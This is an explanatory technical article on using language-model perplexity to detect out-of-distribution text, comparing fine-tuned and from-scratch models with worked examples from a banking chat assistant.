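# Perplexity as an out-of-distribution score for text: fine-tuned and from-scratch language models

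## How perplexity becomes a test for unfamiliar text

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that differ in kind from the data a machine-learning system was built for. One of the simplest methods for text uses a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to upcoming words. The developer trains the model on text of the accepted kind and then measures how badly it predicts each new text, usually by calculating perplexity. The developer treats high perplexity as a sign that the text is out of distribution.

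Suppose a bank's chat assistant sorts each customer request into a class, such as blocked cards, transfers or exchange rates, before answering it. Its developers have collected several thousand requests from these classes. They are a sample of in-distribution (ID) text, which comes from the distribution that a detector should accept. Text from any other distribution is out-of-distribution (OOD), and the detector should flag it. An example is a customer asking, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" Without a detector, the assistant still picks a banking class because it has no others, and the customer may get an answer about payment limits. If a detector flags the request, the assistant can decline to answer, ask for more information or hand the conversation to a person.

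Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, treat this mismatch as a normal condition of dialogue systems, because the training set covers a finite number of intents (kinds of request) while users can type anything. They sort detection methods by the data they need. Some need examples of OOD text, some need class labels for the ID text, and some need neither. Perplexity belongs in the last group, which is much of its appeal, because a developer can't collect examples of every kind of OOD text. If the OOD training examples are all medical questions, for instance, they don't cover recipes, poems or tax queries.

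### From token probabilities to perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "My card was declined at the", a model trained on banking requests might give "shop" a probability of 1/8 and "pharmacy" a probability of 1/500. To score a text, a program goes through it from left to right and records the probability the model gave to each token in the text. *Multi-Level Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses a left-to-right model because the main alternative, a masked model, needs several passes to score a single text. A masked model fills in hidden tokens from the context on both sides.

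By the chain rule of probability, the product of these token probabilities is the probability of the whole text. Products of many small numbers soon become too small for a computer to store, so, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain, software adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. The negative logarithm of a token's probability is its surprise. With base 2 the unit is the bit: a token with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 costs 2 bits, and one with probability 1/8 costs 3. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the mean surprise per token:

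$$\text{perplexity}(x) = 2^{\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_{<i})}$$

Here N is the number of tokens in the text x, and p(x_i | x_{<i}) is the probability the model assigns to the i-th token given the tokens before it.

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their surprises are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, so the mean is 2 bits and the perplexity is 2² = 4. A text with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as hard to predict as a series of choices among four equally likely tokens. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which occurs when the model gives every token a probability of 1. Many papers use natural logarithms and powers of e instead of base 2, which changes the mean surprise but not the perplexity.

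Now compare a second text with only two tokens, each of probability 1/8. It costs 6 bits, its mean is 3, and its perplexity is 8. Total probability and perplexity rank the two texts in opposite orders:

| Text | Total surprise | Total probability | Mean surprise | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four tokens (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/4) | 8 bits | 1/256 | 2 bits | 4 |
| Two tokens (1/8, 1/8) | 6 bits | 1/64 | 3 bits | 8 |

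The model predicted each token of the second text worse than the average token of the first, yet the second text has four times the total probability, only because it is shorter. A detector that used total probability would therefore rate the second text as more familiar. Each further token multiplies the total by a number no greater than 1, so long texts end up with tiny probabilities however ordinary they are. The detection score is an average because dividing the total log-probability by the number of tokens removes this effect.

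The effect is large in real data. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) used paragraph-length IMDB film reviews as ID text and one- or two-sentence reviews from the SST-2 dataset as OOD text. Total log-probability made nearly every short OOD review look more familiar than the ID reviews. Perplexity from the same kind of model ranked about 97% of ID–OOD pairs correctly.

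Even with averaging, short texts are harder to judge than long ones because a single unusual token changes their perplexity more. In a ten-token banking request, for example, nine tokens might have a surprisal of 2 bits each and the tenth, an unusual shop name, 12 bits. The mean is then 3 bits and the perplexity 8, twice what it would be if the name also had a surprisal of 2 bits. A hundred-token message that contains the same name but is otherwise just as predictable has a perplexity of about 4.3. A chat assistant mostly receives short messages, so a single odd token can decide the result.

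*A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) credits perplexity to Jelinek and colleagues in 1977, long before it was used in detection. Perplexity measures only how well a model predicts a text, so a true, well-written answer about ibuprofen can score much higher than a false statement about overdraft fees that uses the usual banking phrases.

### From a score to a detector

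Turning the score into a decision takes four steps.

1. The developer trains a language model on most of the ID text, here the banking requests, and keeps the rest aside.
2. The model scores the requests that the developer kept aside. This yields a range of perplexities that ordinary banking requests produce.
3. The developer picks a threshold near the top of that range. With 1,000 held-out requests, a threshold that 50 of them exceed should lead to false alarms on about 5% of future banking requests.
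4. In use, the system computes the perplexity of each incoming text and flags the text if the perplexity exceeds the threshold.

These steps use no OOD text. The developer can therefore choose the false-alarm rate in advance, but cannot tell from these steps how many OOD texts the detector will catch.

The threshold has to come from held-out text because training lowers the model's perplexity on the texts it trained on. Jurafsky and Martin note that if a test sentence was in the training corpus, the model gives it an artificially high probability, which makes the measured perplexity very inaccurate. A detector's threshold would then be set too low. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at 12 because 5% of the training requests exceed that perplexity. New banking requests, which the model has never trained on, have higher perplexity, and perhaps 30% of them exceed 12. The detector would then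 raise false alarms on 30% of new banking requests instead of the intended 5%. Jurafsky and Martin also warn against testing repeatedly on the same held-out set while changing the model, because the developer's choices gradually adapt to that set. A careful developer uses one held-out batch to set the threshold and another to check the finished detector.

A threshold also applies only to the model it was set for. Perplexity depends on the model's training data and on how it splits text into tokens, and *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) cautions that values from different models or datasets are not directly comparable. A developer who replaces the model has to repeat steps 2 and 3.

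All of this assumes that a model predicts text worse when its training data contained less text of that sort. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested this assumption on OLMo, a family of language models with public pre-training data. The perplexity of short statements correlated strongly with how often their n-grams (runs of neighbouring words) occurred in that data. This is decent evidence that perplexity measures how unfamiliar a text is relative to everything the model trained on. If the training data includes far more than banking requests, a text can have low perplexity without being about banking.

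### How researchers measure a detector

Researchers compare detectors by testing them on both ID and OOD texts, and they often report two measures. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD text scores as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen ID text. Random guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%. FAR95 (the false-alarm rate at 95% recall) is the share of ID texts that the detector wrongly flags when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD texts, so a lower FAR95 is better.

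A small example shows how AUROC and FAR95 can diverge. Four banking requests have perplexities of 6, 9, 12 and 20, and three OOD texts have perplexities of 10, 25 and 40. Pairing each request with each OOD text gives 4 × 3 = 12 pairs. The OOD text at 10 exceeds two of the four requests, and those at 25 and 40 exceed all four, so 10 of the 12 pairs are correct and the AUROC is 83%. For FAR95, catching at least 95% of three texts means catching all three, so the threshold must be just below 10. The requests at 12 and 20 then trigger false alarms, and FAR95 is 50%. The OOD text at 10 puts only two of the 12 pairs in the wrong order, but it lowers the threshold enough to flag half the requests.

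AUROC can also fall below 50%, which means the detector tends to rank OOD texts as more familiar than in-distribution ones. When Arora and colleagues scored the film reviews by total log-probability, the AUROC was near 0, an almost completely reversed ranking.

Neither measure depends on how common OOD texts are, and in practice that matters a great deal. Wu and colleagues report a FAR95 of about 28% for a small model, of the GPT-2 type, that they trained from scratch on CLINC150, a benchmark of requests to a dialogue system in 150 intents with a further set of queries outside all of them. The AUROC of the same model was about 92%, which sounds comfortable. Suppose that a detector with this false-alarm rate receives 10,000 texts, of which 1 in 100 is OOD:

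| | Number of texts | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OOD | 100 | 95 |
| ID | 9,900 | 2,772 |
| All | 10,000 | 2,867 |

Of the 2,867 flagged texts, 95 (3.3%) are OOD. The assistant turns away about 29 customers with ordinary banking requests for each medical question it rightly turns away. If 1 text in 20 were OOD, the same detector's share of correct flags would rise to about 15%. To make half the flags correct when 1 text in 100 is OOD, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to just under 1% while still catching 95% of the OOD texts.

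This is the base-rate fallacy, which people who build intrusion detectors for computer networks encountered long before. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system, because attacks are so rare in the traffic it monitors. For the bank, a 28% false-alarm rate is a nuisance if the assistant responds to a flag by asking "Is this about your account?", but disqualifying if it ends the conversation.

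Practice also differs from the benchmark in how the threshold is set. The FAR95 threshold comes from OOD test texts, which the bank does not have. The bank instead sets its threshold from held-out ID text, and the resulting catch rate may be well above or below 95%.

### Signs and positive classes

Papers in this field write the same detector in different ways, and a reader who compares their numbers has to check two conventions.

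One difference between papers is the sign of the score. Wu and colleagues flag a text when its mean surprise is above the threshold. Mean surprise ranks texts exactly as perplexity does, because the two rise together. Arora and colleagues call their score perplexity, but their formula takes the exponential of the mean log-probability without the minus sign, which gives 1 divided by the perplexity. The two earlier texts, with perplexities of 4 and 8, would score 1/4 and 1/8. Their detector flags a text when its score is below the threshold, so the decisions are the same. But applying the wrong direction to the seven-text case would turn an AUROC of 83% into 17%.

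Detectors of machine-written text use perplexity in the opposite way, flagging low values instead of high ones. The benchmark *Detecting the Machine* (2026) inverts the score because GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo models assign lower perplexity to text from large language models than to human writing. In a banking assistant, a threshold rule from that literature would flag familiar text instead of unfamiliar text.

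Papers also differ in which class they count as positive. Wu and colleagues, and Arora and colleagues, treat OOD as positive, so a false positive is a banking request that the detector flags. Lang and colleagues note that researchers usually treat ID as positive. Their FPR@95 (false-positive rate at 95%) is the share of OOD texts that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of the ID texts. In the seven-text case, accepting at least 95% of four requests means accepting all four, with a threshold just above 20. The detector then also accepts the OOD text at 10, so FPR@95 is 33%, while FAR95 is 50% for the same seven perplexities. Some papers use the name FPR95 for both quantities. AUROC has the same value whichever class is positive, as long as the sign of the score matches that choice.

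### Background shift and semantic shift

So far "OOD" has covered anything that is not a banking request from the original distribution, but texts can differ from the training sample in more than one way. Arora and colleagues divide a text's features into semantic and background features. Semantic features vary with the label the system must predict. In the assistant, these are the words that distinguish a blocked card from a late transfer. Background features, such as genre and style, have the same distribution whatever the label. A change in semantic features is a semantic shift, and a change in background features is a background shift.

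Arora and colleagues illustrate a background shift with a move from film reviews to book reviews, where "best" and "beautifully" still signal praise but "book" replaces "movie". They illustrate a semantic shift with a flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers, a class absent from its training data. At the bank, a card-blocking request written like a solicitor's letter is a background shift. A chatty question about pensions, in a system with no pension class, is a semantic shift. The ibuprofen question changes both kinds of feature, and they classify such mixed cases by the more prominent change.

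The division explains what perplexity responds to. Write s for the semantic features and b for the background features, and assume, as Arora and colleagues do for simplicity, that the two are independent. Then p(x) = p(s) · p(b), and the surprise of a text is the surprise of its semantic features plus that of its background features. Strange style and strange content both raise the score, and the score alone does not reveal which of them did so. Compare the main rival method, which flags a text when the system's own classifier has low confidence in its best label. For a label y,

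$$p(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(b \mid y)\, p(s \mid y)\, p(y) \;\propto\; p(s \mid y)\, p(y)$$

The factor for the background features drops out because it is the same for every label. The solicitor's prose therefore doesn't affect an ideal classifier's predictions, so the classifier's confidence can't reveal a pure background shift, but perplexity can. Perplexity is weaker at detecting semantic shifts. In "How do I move my pension to another account?", nearly every token is as predictable as in an ordinary transfer request, and averaging dilutes the effect of the one important word, "pension". Arora and colleagues found this general pattern in real datasets too, with some exceptions.

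The people who run the system must decide whether a background shift should trigger a flag. Lang and colleagues focus their survey on semantic shift. For cases where the labels stay the same and only the domain or style changes, they describe a separate line of research that tries to make the system work on the new text. On that view, flagging the solicitor's letter is a mistake, because the assistant could have blocked the card. A bank that has never checked how its assistant handles such letters might still prefer the flag. Researchers also make this decision when they choose a test set, often without saying so. Holding out some classes of a dataset as OOD text mostly tests semantic shift. If the OOD text comes from another corpus, the style usually changes as well, and a detector can score well on style alone.

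### Two ways to obtain the model

Developers can either fine-tune a base model, which has already been pre-trained on broad text, on the ID text, or train a model from random weights on the ID text only. Both approaches can use the same architecture, perplexity formula and steps for setting the threshold, but the models learn their probabilities from different texts. A base model's pre-training corpus may have contained the OOD texts that the detector later has to flag, or near copies of them. Wu and colleagues point out that such leakage can give those texts perplexities as low as those of ID texts. A from-scratch model avoids leakage, but it has to learn all its English from the ID text, such as a bank's few thousand requests. Wu and colleagues argue that training on ID text alone can also leave the perplexities of ID and OOD texts overlapping, because the training doesn't push unfamiliar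 meanings away from familiar ones.

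## Scoring with a model fine-tuned from a pre-trained checkpoint

A bank with a few thousand requests can fine-tune a language model already trained on English text instead of training one from scratch. The developer loads a checkpoint, a file containing the weights of a base model, and continues next-token training on the banking requests alone. The training program computes the mean surprise of a small batch of requests, adjusts the weights slightly to lower it and moves on to the next batch. One pass through all the requests is an epoch. After training, the developer uses held-out requests to set a threshold, then scores incoming messages by their perplexity.

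Fine-tuning a small model takes little compute. Wu and colleagues used the small version of GPT-2, with about 124 million weights, for their fine-tuned detector. They trained it for 5 epochs on CLINC150 and for 30 epochs on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to internet discussion groups. Training each model took about half an hour on a single graphics processor.

Training lowers mean surprise, which is also the detection score, but it uses only ID text. No step directly raises the scores of text that the detector should flag, such as recipes or medical questions. Any change in those scores is a side effect of better predictions for banking requests.

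### Base surprise and the gain from fine-tuning

Any text has one mean surprise under the base model and another under the fine-tuned model. The difference between them is the gain from fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned score splits into two terms:

$$s_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) = s_{\text{base}}(x) - g(x), \qquad g(x) = \frac{1}{N}\log_2\frac{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)}$$

Here s is the mean surprise in bits per token, g is the gain and N is the number of tokens. The split follows from the definition of g and holds for every text.

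The base surprise depends on how common a text's wording, spelling and subject are in general English. It would be the same for a hospital's detector as for a bank's, so it carries no information about which texts a particular detector should accept. Only the gain from fine-tuning carries that information. Dividing the fine-tuned model's probability by the base model's isolates the gain, whereas perplexity combines it with the base surprise.

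The following example, with invented numbers, shows how this goes wrong. Banking requests are often terse and full of product names and typos, so suppose the base model's loss on a typical one is 5.0 bits per token. Its loss is only 3.6 on plain web prose, such as a recipe, and 6.0 on a question about an obscure topic, such as church organ repair. Fine-tuning lowers the loss a lot on the banking request, slightly on the recipe and not at all on the organ question.

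| Text (illustrative values) | Base surprise | Gain | Fine-tuned surprise | Perplexity after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banking request (ID) | 5.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 11.3 |
| Plain web prose (OOD) | 3.6 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 10.6 |
| Obscure topic (OOD) | 6.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 64.0 |

The detector easily flags the organ question but misses the recipe, which it scores as more familiar than the banking request. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because the developer would have to set it below 3.4 bits to flag the recipe, and the detector would then flag the typical banking request too. The gain does separate the two texts clearly, at 1.5 bits against 0.2.

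In general, an OOD text scores as more familiar than an ID text when its head start under the base model exceeds the extra gain that fine-tuning gives the ID text:

$$s_{\text{base}}(\text{ID}) - s_{\text{base}}(\text{OOD}) \;>\; g(\text{ID}) - g(\text{OOD})$$

In the example, the 1.4-bit head start exceeds the 1.3-bit extra gain. The result depends on which text is ID. If a recipe site fine-tuned the same base model on its recipes, the recipes' surprise might fall from 3.6 to 3.0 bits while that of banking requests stayed close to 5.0, so the detector would easily separate the two. Fine-tuned perplexity is most likely to fail when the ID text is harder to predict than ordinary English.

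Reversed rankings also occur in practice. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned PEGASUS, a pre-trained summarisation model, on BBC articles with short summaries. They then used it to summarise texts from other sources, with the perplexity of each summary as the OOD score. The AUROC was 42% for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, so their summaries tended to have lower perplexity than those of BBC articles. It was 67% for a mixture of other news publications, between 80% and 85% for casual dialogues and 91% for stories from Reddit.

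This fits the split, since news prose from another publisher is easy for a model with broad pre-training. But the evidence is indirect, because the score measures the model's own output rather than the incoming article, and the model has already selected that output for high probability. Ren and colleagues also tested a translation model trained on English–French sentence pairs, without starting from a language-model checkpoint. Its AUROC was 34% on IT texts and 36% on medical texts, so pre-training can't be the only cause of reversed rankings.

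### Leakage or general fluency

An OOD text can have low base surprise for two reasons. One is leakage, where the base model trained on that text, or a near copy, and retained some of it. The other is general fluency, where pre-training lowered the surprise of all ordinary prose, so a recipe gets lower surprise whether or not it was in the corpus. Wu and colleagues suggested leakage as a possible reason for the fine-tuned model's errors but did not test it. They also conjectured that pre-training leaves the weights near a poor solution for the ID text, which fine-tuning doesn't fully escape. In support, they plotted text representations in two dimensions and found the ID texts more scattered for the fine-tuned model than for the from-scratch one. The plot can suggest an explanation, but it doesn't measure the effect on perplexity.

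Texts written after the corpus was complete can help show whether leakage or general fluency causes the misses. A recipe posted last week can't have leaked into a corpus collected two years ago. If leakage is the cause, new recipes should have clearly higher surprise than comparable old ones from the corpus, and the detector should catch more of them. If general fluency is the cause, new recipes should pass almost as often as old ones. The developer can avoid leakage by testing on new texts, which gives a fairer estimate of the detector's accuracy. Misses caused by general fluency would continue in use, however recent the customers' messages were.

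New texts also contain new names and events, which raise perplexity even without leakage, so a comparison by date has to match texts by subject and style. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) attribute some earlier successes at recognising training texts to the use of later-dated comparison texts, which shared fewer word sequences with the training corpus.

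When a model's training corpus is public, perplexity on a text can be compared directly with how often the text's word sequences occur in that corpus. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* altered a set of short true and false statements with typing errors, stray punctuation, negation, unusual word order and translation into French and Spanish. For each statement, it counted how often the 6-grams occurred in Dolma, OLMo's open corpus, averaged the counts and took the logarithm. Across the versions of the dataset, this measure had a correlation of −0.69 with mean perplexity under OLMo 7B Instruct, so versions with rarer word sequences tended to have higher perplexity.

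That correlation is limited support for a detector, because each data point is the average of a whole altered dataset and the reported degrees of freedom imply only twelve points. It doesn't establish that perplexity ranks individual texts by their presence in the corpus. It also doesn't separate leakage from general fluency, because a new sentence can consist entirely of common 6-grams. Negating the statements reversed their meaning but left their average perplexity unchanged, so the base term responded far more to the form of these sentences than to their meaning.

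### How much a model retains of one text

If leakage greatly lowers surprise, low scores should identify training texts. Duan and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of models trained on a public corpus called the Pile. They compared training texts with texts that the Pile's creators had held out from the same sources. For the model with 12 billion parameters, mean surprise separated the two groups with an AUROC of only 51.3%. The AUROC was 51.6% for Wikipedia and 52.7% for scientific preprints. Only code from GitHub had a much higher AUROC, at about 68%.

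This is strong evidence against leakage as the usual cause of low surprise in texts that a base model was trained on once or a few times. The evidence is incomplete, however, because many held-out texts share passages with the training set. On average, about a third of the 7-grams in the held-out Wikipedia texts and 39% of those in the held-out preprints also occurred in training texts. Leaked fragments may therefore lower surprise in both the training and held-out texts, and comparing the two groups can't reveal an effect they share. Duan and colleagues found that held-out texts with less overlap were easier to tell apart from training texts.

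Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, approach the question through storage capacity. They divide a model's information about a text into generalisation, which comes from regularities of the language, and unintended memorisation, which is specific to the training sample. In practice, they compare the trained model with a larger reference model trained on much broader data. The memorised part is how many fewer bits the trained model needs to encode the text than the reference model, or zero if it needs no fewer. This division closely matches the one between general fluency and leakage.

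To find how much a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random token sequences, where there is nothing to generalise. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter and then could store no more. The paper cites a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens as an example of current practice. By their estimate, that model would have a capacity of about 29 billion bits, or roughly 0.002 bits per training token. The recipe in the example above had a head start of 1.4 bits per token, about 700 times as much. The capacity figure is extrapolated from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, but even if it were wrong by a factor of ten, average memorisation would be far too small to explain such a head start.

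A model can still retain a measurable trace of a single text. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used a more powerful test that compares the target with many reference models. They trained GPT-2-type models of up to 1 billion parameters and could recognise training texts better than chance, but the AUROC stayed below 70% in practical settings. A perplexity detector has no reference models, so the trace would affect its decisions only if it stood out from the ordinary differences in perplexity between texts.

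Averages also hide the texts a model has memorised almost completely. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a legal analysis of memorisation and copyright, cites an experiment that extracted about 2.9 million different fifty-token sequences of training data from the 65-billion-parameter Llama model. A passage the model can reproduce word for word has a surprise close to zero, whatever its subject. Duan and colleagues found that removing duplicates from the corpus made training texts harder to recognise, which suggests that repeated texts are easier to recognise.

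General fluency therefore better explains most misses on ordinary, rarely copied prose. Leakage is a serious concern for famous passages, standard legal wording, licence texts and public benchmarks with many copies online. A developer who tests the bank's detector on an old benchmark may see leakage that would rarely occur with new customer messages. However, all these measurements are of base models, and fine-tuning on banking requests could weaken the model's memory of other texts.

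### What fine-tuning added to BERT

To learn whether the gain helps at all, one can compare a fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning. Mai, Davies and Griffin (2022), in *Self-Supervised Losses for One-Class Textual Anomaly Detection*, included this comparison. They began with BERT, a pre-trained masked model, and fine-tuned it on ID text for up to 30,000 steps, stopping earlier if the loss on held-out ID text no longer improved. They used three training objectives and took the loss from each as the OOD score:

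- The masked objective hides 15% of the tokens, and the model fills them in.
- The causal objective is ordinary next-token prediction, with perplexity as the score.
- The contrastive objective processes a sentence twice with different parts of the network switched off at random, and trains the model to match the two results and tell them apart from other sentences.

The tests covered six datasets, including news articles, film reviews, newsgroup posts and company emails. For semantic anomalies, Mai and colleagues treated some classes of a dataset as ID and the rest as OOD. For instance, business news might be ID and sports news OOD. For syntactic anomalies, they shuffled the words of ID sentences, so that "voip gaining ground despite cost concerns" became "concerns voip despite cost ground gaining". The shuffled sentence contains the same words, so a detector has to use word order to distinguish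 it from the original.

Fine-tuned models detected both kinds of anomaly better than un-tuned BERT, except that the contrastive objective did not help with shuffled words. That objective compares whole sentences, which probably makes it less sensitive to the position of individual words. The causal objective worked best on subtle shuffling. When Mai and colleagues shuffled blocks of four words instead of single words, its AUROC fell by 4%, compared with 11% for the masked objective.

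The paper's headline AUROC gains, 11.6% for semantic anomalies and 22.8% for syntactic ones, are over existing detection methods. It shows the improvement over un-tuned BERT only in charts. That un-tuned baseline uses the masked loss, so only the masked version isolates the effect of fine-tuning; the causal version also changes the objective. BERT was not pre-trained on next-token prediction, so un-tuned BERT provides no matching surprise score from which to subtract the causal version's score.

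The design also made the task easier for a fine-tuned model because ID and OOD texts came from the same dataset and so should have had similar base surprise. Mai and colleagues removed punctuation and common function words before training, which left strings far from ordinary prose and probably made general fluency matter even less. Their results support the claim that the gain contains useful information about the ID distribution. They are much weaker evidence about how a bank detector would perform on fluent, fully punctuated messages from anywhere.

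In a further test, OOD examples made up 5%, 10% or 15% of the training data. This simulates what happens when a developer collects old chat messages and fails to remove every irrelevant one. The fine-tuned models still had higher average AUROC than the alternatives, and the contrastive objective appeared the most robust.

Wu and colleagues cite the paper both for fine-tuning and for training a language model from scratch. But its main text and appendix describe only fine-tuning from pre-trained BERT for the three objectives, so it provides no evidence about from-scratch models.

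### Training length and low-rank updates

Before the first training step, the gain from fine-tuning is zero, so the score equals the surprise under the pre-trained checkpoint. As training proceeds, the surprise of new banking requests falls quickly at first and then more slowly. After too many epochs it rises again, because the model fits details of the training requests that don't recur in new ones. Practitioners usually keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out in-distribution text.

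The checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss predicts banking requests best, but it may not be the best at detecting OOD text. Suppose the values in the table, 3.5 bits for requests and 3.4 for recipes, come from that checkpoint. After ten more epochs, new requests might rise to 3.7 bits and recipes to 4.2, because the weights have moved away from general English. The detector would then rank the pair correctly, even though the model predicts both texts worse. With another dataset, requests might rise faster than recipes, and the extra training would make detection worse. A developer without OOD examples can't tell which has happened.

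Repeated training on the same texts strengthens a model's memory of them. Duan and colleagues found that training texts became steadily easier to recognise with more epochs. *Quantifying Memorization and Detecting Training Data of Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) reports a similar effect in models trained on Japanese newspaper articles, where the longest passage reproduced exactly grew from 25 characters after one epoch to 48 after fifteen. For the bank, each additional epoch can widen the difference in perplexity between training requests and new ones, so it is even more important to set the threshold using held-out requests.

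Developers often fine-tune large models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead of changing all the weights. LoRA freezes the base model and trains a small correction to selected weight matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction is the product of a 4,096 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 4,096 matrix. Together, these two matrices have 131,072 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

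A rank-16 update should keep the model closer to its starting point. If it lowers the score by only 1.2 bits on banking requests and 0.1 on recipes, the requests end at 3.8 bits and the recipes at 3.5. The recipes then score 0.3 bits lower than the requests, up from 0.1, because surprisal under the base model makes up more of the score. A higher rank should narrow this gap, unless rank 16 is already enough to learn everything the model can from the requests.

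Measurements of this effect are hard to find. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, applied LoRA to Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They used rank 16, typically trained for 10 to 20 epochs, and kept the checkpoint with the best evaluation loss. They did not vary the rank or compare LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same data.

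Zhang and colleagues include plain likelihood as a baseline, but it can't supply the missing results for larger models, because its formula contains the un-tuned model's probability and the score is a total rather than an average per token. With long newsgroup posts as ID text and short film-review sentences as OOD text, its AUROC was below 1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difference in length, an effect Arora and colleagues had found with total log-probability in 2021.

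## Scoring with a model trained from scratch on in-distribution text

A bank that trains its detector from scratch can use the same architecture as GPT-2 but start with small random weights instead of the pre-trained ones. At first the model gives roughly equal probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, so every token has a surprisal of about 15.6 bits, whether it belongs to a banking request, a recipe or a string of nonsense. Each training step then raises the probabilities of the tokens that come next in the banking requests and lowers those of other tokens.

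The model first learns which words are common in the requests, such as "card" and "account". With more training it also learns phrasing ("rate" often follows "exchange") and word order ("How do I" comes before a verb). The perplexity of recipes falls only where they resemble banking requests, as in "how long does it take".

Before training, a from-scratch model assigns nearly the same perplexity to every text, so differences between its final scores come almost entirely from what it learns from ID text. A recipe no longer has the low initial perplexity that let it pass the fine-tuned detector. Training from scratch also rules out leakage, provided that the bank's own sample contains no OOD texts.

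### What a borrowed tokenizer brings in

The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is often built from broad text. An algorithm processes a large corpus and gives frequent strings their own tokens. "Recipe" may therefore be a single token in the bank's system even if no customer has ever typed it. *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP* (Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2022) used the tokenizers of pre-trained BERT models even for networks trained from scratch. Wu and colleagues don't state which tokenizer their from-scratch model uses, but it is probably GPT-2's.

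A tokenizer holds no next-token probabilities, so it can't make a leaked passage easy to predict, but it changes the number of tokens over which the score averages. Suppose a text has a total surprise of 60 bits under two systems, but one splits it into 12 tokens and the other into 15. The means are 5 and 4 bits, and the perplexities are 32 and 16. A developer can avoid borrowing a tokenizer by building one from the ID text or by predicting single characters. But a tokenizer built from banking requests would probably break "ibuprofen" into many small pieces, and those that are easy to predict would lower the average and partly hide the strange word.

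### The cost of missing data

Without pre-training, the model has to learn every word from the bank's sample. A legitimate request of 20 tokens, each with a surprisal of 4 bits, has a perplexity of 16. If one of those tokens is instead a shop name that never occurred in training, its surprisal might be 15 bits, close to the value for an untrained model. The mean then becomes (19 × 4 + 15) / 20 = 4.55 bits, and perplexity rises to about 23.

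| Unseen tokens among 20 | Mean surprise | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.00 bits | 16 |
| 1 | 4.55 bits | 23 |
| 2 | 5.10 bits | 34 |
| 3 | 5.65 bits | 50 |

With a threshold of 20, a single new name is enough to cause a false alarm. The name's effect on the score may be larger than the table shows, because the model has also never trained on that name as context, so its predictions for the next few tokens may be worse.

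If the bank sets its threshold on held-out requests, as it should, some of them will also contain new names, so the threshold might be 30 instead of 20. False alarms stay at the intended 5%, but the detector now accepts every OOD text with a perplexity between 20 and 30. Missing data can therefore reduce the catch rate even when the false-alarm rate looks fine.

Published tests use small training sets. Wu and colleagues' sets range from 577 newsgroup posts to 30,521 dialogue requests. They used at most 128 tokens per text, so the smallest set provides at most about 74,000 tokens to train a model with about 124 million weights.

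The opposite error occurs when an OOD text reuses the words and sentence patterns of the ID text. Consider "Is there a fee to transfer my library card to another branch?" Bank customers use all of these words except "library". If "library" has a surprisal of 15 bits and the other 12 tokens, including the question mark, have 3 bits each, the mean is 3.9 bits and the perplexity is about 15. The library question passes as ID, with a lower perplexity than the bank customer's text with the unusual shop name, which scores 23. Both texts contain one word absent from the training data, and the model has little basis for treating "library" as a change of subject and the shop name as a detail.

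### The claim about compact representations

Wu and colleagues offer another explanation for why ID and OOD perplexities overlap. A language model turns each token into internal vectors, and averaging these over a text gives one vector for that text. They suggest that training on ID text alone, with no other constraint, may spread the ID vectors over a larger region. OOD texts would then be more likely to fall among them and receive similar perplexities.

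To test this, one would measure distances in the model's full vector space and divide the typical distance between two ID texts by the distance from an OOD text to its nearest ID texts. The ratio is more useful than the raw distances because doubling every vector would double the distances without mixing the two groups any further. If the hypothesis is right, the ratio should be higher for from-scratch models than for fine-tuned ones across several datasets and random starting weights, and the OOD texts that the detector misses should be the ones that lie among the ID texts. The missed texts need a separate check because the average vector of a text doesn't determine the probabilities of its tokens, so two texts can lie close together and still have very different perplexities.

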